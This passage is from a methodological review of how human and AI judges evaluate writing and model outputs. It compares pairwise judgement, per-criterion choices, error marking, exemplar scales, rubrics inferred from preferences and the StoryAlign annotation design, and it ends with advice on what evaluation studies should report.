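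### Comparing on one criterion at a time

In this design, the judge picks a winner on each criterion, and the researchers calculate a separate ranking for each criterion from those choices. The judge's severity still cancels out, as it does in an overall comparison.

In *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements* (Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut, 2025), 27 judges, mostly experienced teachers, compared 300 pieces of writing by Austrian pupils learning English. They compared the texts as wholes, with the instruction "Choose the better response", and separately on task achievement, coherence, grammar and vocabulary. According to questionnaires and a later think-aloud exercise with eight of the judges, they generally relied on features relevant to the exam under both formats, and most reached their decisions much as they would when marking.

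The extra criteria may not change the ranking much. In *A new Comparative Judgement (CJ) approach* (Rushton and Crisp, 2024), ten assessors compared exam scripts both overall and by criterion. The two sets of ranks correlated strongly, and the assessors didn't find judging by criterion much easier. Using four criteria also requires four decisions per pair, and more reading if each criterion has its own session. The main benefit is that the criteria help explain why a text ranks where it does.

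Petrova and colleagues asked participants to pick a winner on four criteria as well as overall. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style, a difference that an overall ranking would hide. But on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the verdicts were ties, compared with 10% overall. Participants chose their own topics, and chats about subjects like cooking or sport rarely test a model's ethics, so judges often had little to compare.

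AI judges seem to work better when they compare two answers on each criterion than when they score each answer separately. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested how well AI judges predict which of two pieces of code people prefer. A method that scored each answer separately was right 47.5% of the time, while one that compared the two answers on each criterion was right 61.8% of the time. The methods used different rubrics, so comparing may not explain the whole gap. A judge that gave one overall verdict was right about 60.4% of the time, so the criteria added little.

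### Marking errors side by side

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time, mark errors in two translations side by side, or just choose the better of two. The same three translators judged each passage in all three ways.

| | Marking one at a time | Marking side by side | Choosing only |
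|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Consistency improved the most. If two translations contain the same mistake, a translator should mark it in both. Otherwise, one translation can win just because the translator overlooked the mistake there and caught it in the other. For pairs that translators saw together, a measure of this consistency rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German.

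Changing the method also changed many individual verdicts. The translators' choices matched the verdicts from their one-at-a-time marking on only about 55% of passages, counting ties as a possible verdict. Some of the disagreement may come from translators changing their minds between 2023, when they did the one-at-a-time marking, and 2024, when they did the rest. Yet for nine of the ten pairs of translation systems, the same system came out ahead under all three methods, and the one exception wasn't statistically significant.

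Song and colleagues estimate that just choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but it leaves no record of what was wrong. Marking errors would be harder in fiction, because a plot that never gets going can't be marked at one spot in the text the way a mistranslated word can.

### Scoring against fixed example texts

A judge can also compare every new text with the same few examples, each with a known score. *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 183 texts in which Belgian schoolchildren explained to an alien what a school is. Two university students placed each text on a scale with five example texts, which had scores from 70 to 130 and notes on their strengths and weaknesses. Two groups of six other students made pairwise comparisons, one with half an hour's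 training and one without.

The average scores of the two students who used the examples had a reliability of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for the trained comparison group and 0.79 for the untrained one. Their scores correlated at 0.87 with the trained group's scores and 0.81 with the untrained group's. Everyone worked for about four hours, so the example scale took about 8 hours in total and each set of comparisons about 24. But only two people used the examples, and another pair might have agreed less.

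The example texts were also among the texts that the other groups compared, which makes it possible to check the spacing of the scale:

| Example text | Score on the example scale | Score from trained comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 130 | 121 |
| Good | 115 | 111 |
| Average | 100 | 98 |
| Weak | 85 | 94 |
| Worst | 70 | 74 |

Both methods put the examples in the same order, but the equal 15-point steps became steps of 20, 4, 13 and 10. The weak example was apparently almost as good as the average one. On the example scale, about half the texts scored between the average example and the good one.

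Bouwer and colleagues describe a two-stage design that deals with the uneven steps. Judges first compare a sample of texts in pairs, and researchers pick examples from the resulting ranking, each with its score from the comparisons. Individual judges then score all later texts against those examples. Only the first sample needs the laborious comparisons, so the design saves work when there are many texts to score.

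Examples help only with the task they come from, so a set about schools doesn't help with a story about dentists. When the examples are stories, readers also won't agree on which one belongs at the top, the same problem that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's reference texts had. Karpinska and colleagues gave their crowd workers a weaker form of this help by showing a single human-written story beside each machine-written one.

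### Choosing first and explaining afterwards

Another option is to let readers choose freely between texts, then ask them why. The choice comes first because filling in a list of criteria beforehand can influence it, as seems to have happened with Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers.

Education researchers mostly use judges' written reasons to check what the judges are rewarding. *Validity of comparative judgement to assess academic writing* analyses these reasons to identify which dimensions of quality influenced judges' choices. According to the studies that Sickinger and colleagues review, judges generally consider relevant features, but some have also taken handwriting into account, which could not have been seen from their votes alone.

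Readers who give reasons after choosing may fit those reasons to their choice, so someone who chose Story A for its jokes may also credit it with the better plot. At least some readers didn't do this when comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, because R1 won on three of the five qualities but lost overall. Ticking a winner for each criterion takes seconds, while writing reasons takes longer but lets readers mention things that nobody thought to list.

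### Working out a rubric from choices

With enough choices, researchers can try to infer the criteria behind them. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) has a language model do this in four steps:

1. Propose criteria that would put a set of responses in their known order of preference.
2. Rank the responses using only those criteria.
3. Revise the criteria if the ranking comes out wrong.
4. Merge the criteria from many such sets into a short list.

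A list of criteria inferred from people's preferences may not match what they had in mind. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a completed rubric implies a choice, since one text gets the higher total, but a choice doesn't show which criteria each text met. If readers prefer Story A to Story B, the reason could be that A "is funny", "has an unpredictable plot" or "spends time on a character's childhood". Only comparing more pairs can show which of these criteria mattered to them.

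*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) has the model identify what distinguishes two responses instead of what makes a response good, and keeps one shared bank of criteria for all prompts. It assumes that a fairly small set of criteria, such as factuality, completeness and safety, will recur across prompts, which is more plausible for factual answers than for fiction.

A criterion can also distinguish texts without predicting which one people prefer. *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of length, which may differ in many pairs while people choose the longer text only about half the time. Its method keeps a criterion only if the chosen text scores higher on it in a large enough share of pairs. However, it checks this on the same pairs the criteria came from, so some criteria could pass by chance. A separate set of choices would be a better test.

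The strongest result comes from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which adds new criteria during training by comparing the model's responses. This beat training on human-written rubrics alone by up to 8 percentage points on three benchmarks. Two of those benchmarks use AI judges to compare answers, so the gain doesn't show that human readers would notice an improvement.

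A rubric derived from readers' choices inherits the faults of those choices. If voters favoured longer answers, length would pass the test in *PReMISE*. The test can also discard a criterion that matters most to many readers. In the company's tie, the funnier text won half the time, so the test would drop humour as uninformative, even though humour decided every vote by half the readers.

### A rubric for one reader

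*PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) creates a separate rubric for each reader. It gives a language model either one earlier choice the reader made between two plots or four of the reader's film reviews with ratings. The model describes the reader's tastes and then, playing the part of that reader, writes three to five criteria. It scores a draft story against them and suggests changes, and the story goes through up to seven rounds of revision.

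The main competing system revised its stories using the six fixed HANNA criteria. An AI judge compared each pair of plots twice, once in each order, and the researchers dropped every pair on which its two verdicts differed, about half on average. The judge preferred the personalised plots in 83% of the remaining pairs. If the dropped pairs had counted as ties, the win rate would have been around 66%.

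The rubric seems to explain most of the gain on plots. The full system beat a version without a rubric 69% of the time, but it beat a version with a rubric but no description of the reader only 51% of the time. On short film synopses, versions without a rubric scored just as well.

Fourteen graduate students also each ranked four sets of three stories. The stories revised using personalised rubrics had an average rank of 1.35, against 1.98 for those revised using fixed criteria. Students who thought their rubric suited them tended to give the stories higher scores, though some may have been generous with both. The experiment shows that such rubrics can help a model revise a story, but it didn't test whether they predict which of two finished stories a reader will choose, which is what an evaluator would need.

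Each round of revision on the longer plots adds about 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For evaluation, the greater difficulties are that every reader has to supply a history and that evaluators can't simply average scores from different rubrics.

### StoryAlign: AI scores with human checks

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, combined scores and rankings on a larger scale. They wanted a test set showing which of four stories people prefer, without paying people to rank every set from scratch. For 624 story premises, they worked as follows:

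1. Four language models each wrote a story.
2. Four AI judges scored every story for creativity, coherence, fluency, characterisation and relevance, and also gave it an overall score. Each judge's overall scores produced a ranking.
3. The researchers calculated Kendall's tau for every pair of judges and took the average.
4. If the average was below 0.6, people ranked the four stories themselves. This happened for 230 premises.
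5. For the other 394, the researchers averaged the judges' overall scores into one ranking and asked people to confirm it. If a checker couldn't decide, the AI ranking stood.

Checking took about 30% less time than ranking from scratch. The annotators were English students with bachelor's degrees, and the annotation and its software cost about $10,000.

The saving depends on the AI judges being right when they agree. If all four overrate polished prose, they will agree closely and the set will get only the lighter check. Checkers who see the stories already in order may also favour that order, and cases where they are unsure count as support for it.

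Judges can agree closely on the whole ranking but disagree about the winner. Suppose two judges rank the stories A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. The judges are evenly split on which story is best, but the average tau is 0.78, so the set gets the lighter check. This matters because the task in the finished test is only to pick the best story.

The researchers also use the AI scores on the five dimensions to explain why each winner was chosen. They label each set with the quality that most separated the winner from the rest, so a set labelled "creativity" doesn't show that human readers chose the story for its creativity.

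For another 600 premises, a story by a Reddit user was compared with three AI stories. The researchers assumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators to verify this. They dropped the 91 sets that annotators were unsure about, and the human story stayed first in all the remaining 509. This result is surprisingly one-sided, given how often general readers in other studies preferred machine writing. Asking annotators to confirm an answer probably contributed to it.

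When Xia and colleagues tried an existing AI scoring method on their test set, it picked the labelled winner in 94% of the AI-only sets but only 54% of the sets with a human story. Most of the AI-only labels began as AI scores, which gave another AI scorer an advantage on those sets. AI judges may well also undervalue human writing. A fairer check would have people rank a random sample of the agreed sets from scratch, in shuffled order, and report how often the winner changed.

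### Which design suits which question

Pairwise comparison is the natural way to find out which of two models readers prefer, as long as those readers resemble the people who will use the models. Readers should see several texts from each model, or answer Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's question about which system writes better. Criteria can help explain the readers' overall choice but shouldn't replace it.

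A text can win every comparison and still be too weak to meet a standard. A checklist works for judging texts against a standard when people can name the requirements, as with a legal memo that has to apply the right test. Fixed examples are better when quality is hard to itemise. *Using pairwise comparison and ordered exemplars* (Humphry, Adie and colleagues, 2023) combines comparison with fixed examples for narrative writing. Texts are first ordered by comparison, and judges then use the ordered examples to decide where to set the standards.

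A developer who wants to know what to fix needs evaluators to apply criteria or mark errors. Before the checklist is written, it is useful to have evaluators choose between outputs and write down their reasons, because those reasons can reveal faults that belong on it.

The safest way to find out whether this year's model beats last year's is to have the same readers compare the two on the same prompts, using the old model's saved texts if it is no longer available. Leaderboard scores from different years may not be comparable, even on the same site. Petrova and colleagues score each model by its expected total points against all the others, so the maximum was 27 with 28 models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a later version of the data with 33 models, where the same formula would give a maximum of 32. A model's score could therefore rise just because weak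 models were added.

Rubric totals avoid that problem, but judges should re-mark some of last year's texts each year to check for drift. Education researchers have methods for connecting scales in this way. *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work* (van Daal, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2022) introduces a collection that includes a method for extending a comparison scale through a core set of linking texts.

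### What a study should report

Unless researchers describe how they collected the verdicts, readers can't tell error from taste, or the effect of the method from the effect of the judges. Researchers should start with who the judges were, including their relevant training and reading habits, and how they were recruited and paid. Petrova and colleagues, a good model, recruited through Prolific at £9 an hour, removed people after three warnings for low effort, and report that these removals affected under 1.6% of the sample.

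Researchers should report the exact question they asked judges, along with any criteria or examples the judges saw. "Choose the better response" leaves the standard to the judge, while Bouwer and colleagues told their comparison groups to consider structure, ideas and word choice. Researchers should also report whether judges could call a tie, how many did, and how the analysis treated those ties. The translators' tie rate more than doubled when they chose between translations instead of marking them one at a time, so win rates that exclude ties can cover quite different shares of the verdicts under the two methods.

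Time per judgement helps to show whether people read the texts, if researchers measure it by the gaps between submissions, as Karpinska and colleagues did. Researchers should state whether agreement figures describe single judges or pooled ones. They should also calculate agreement within each group of readers as well as overall, and report how consistent readers were when they judged the same texts twice.

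Finally, evaluators should report the results and the number of judgements separately for each group. Petrova and colleagues collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons in each of their 22 groups and released the individual verdicts. Someone choosing a model for older users can reweight those verdicts to match that audience, which a single published ranking wouldn't allow.
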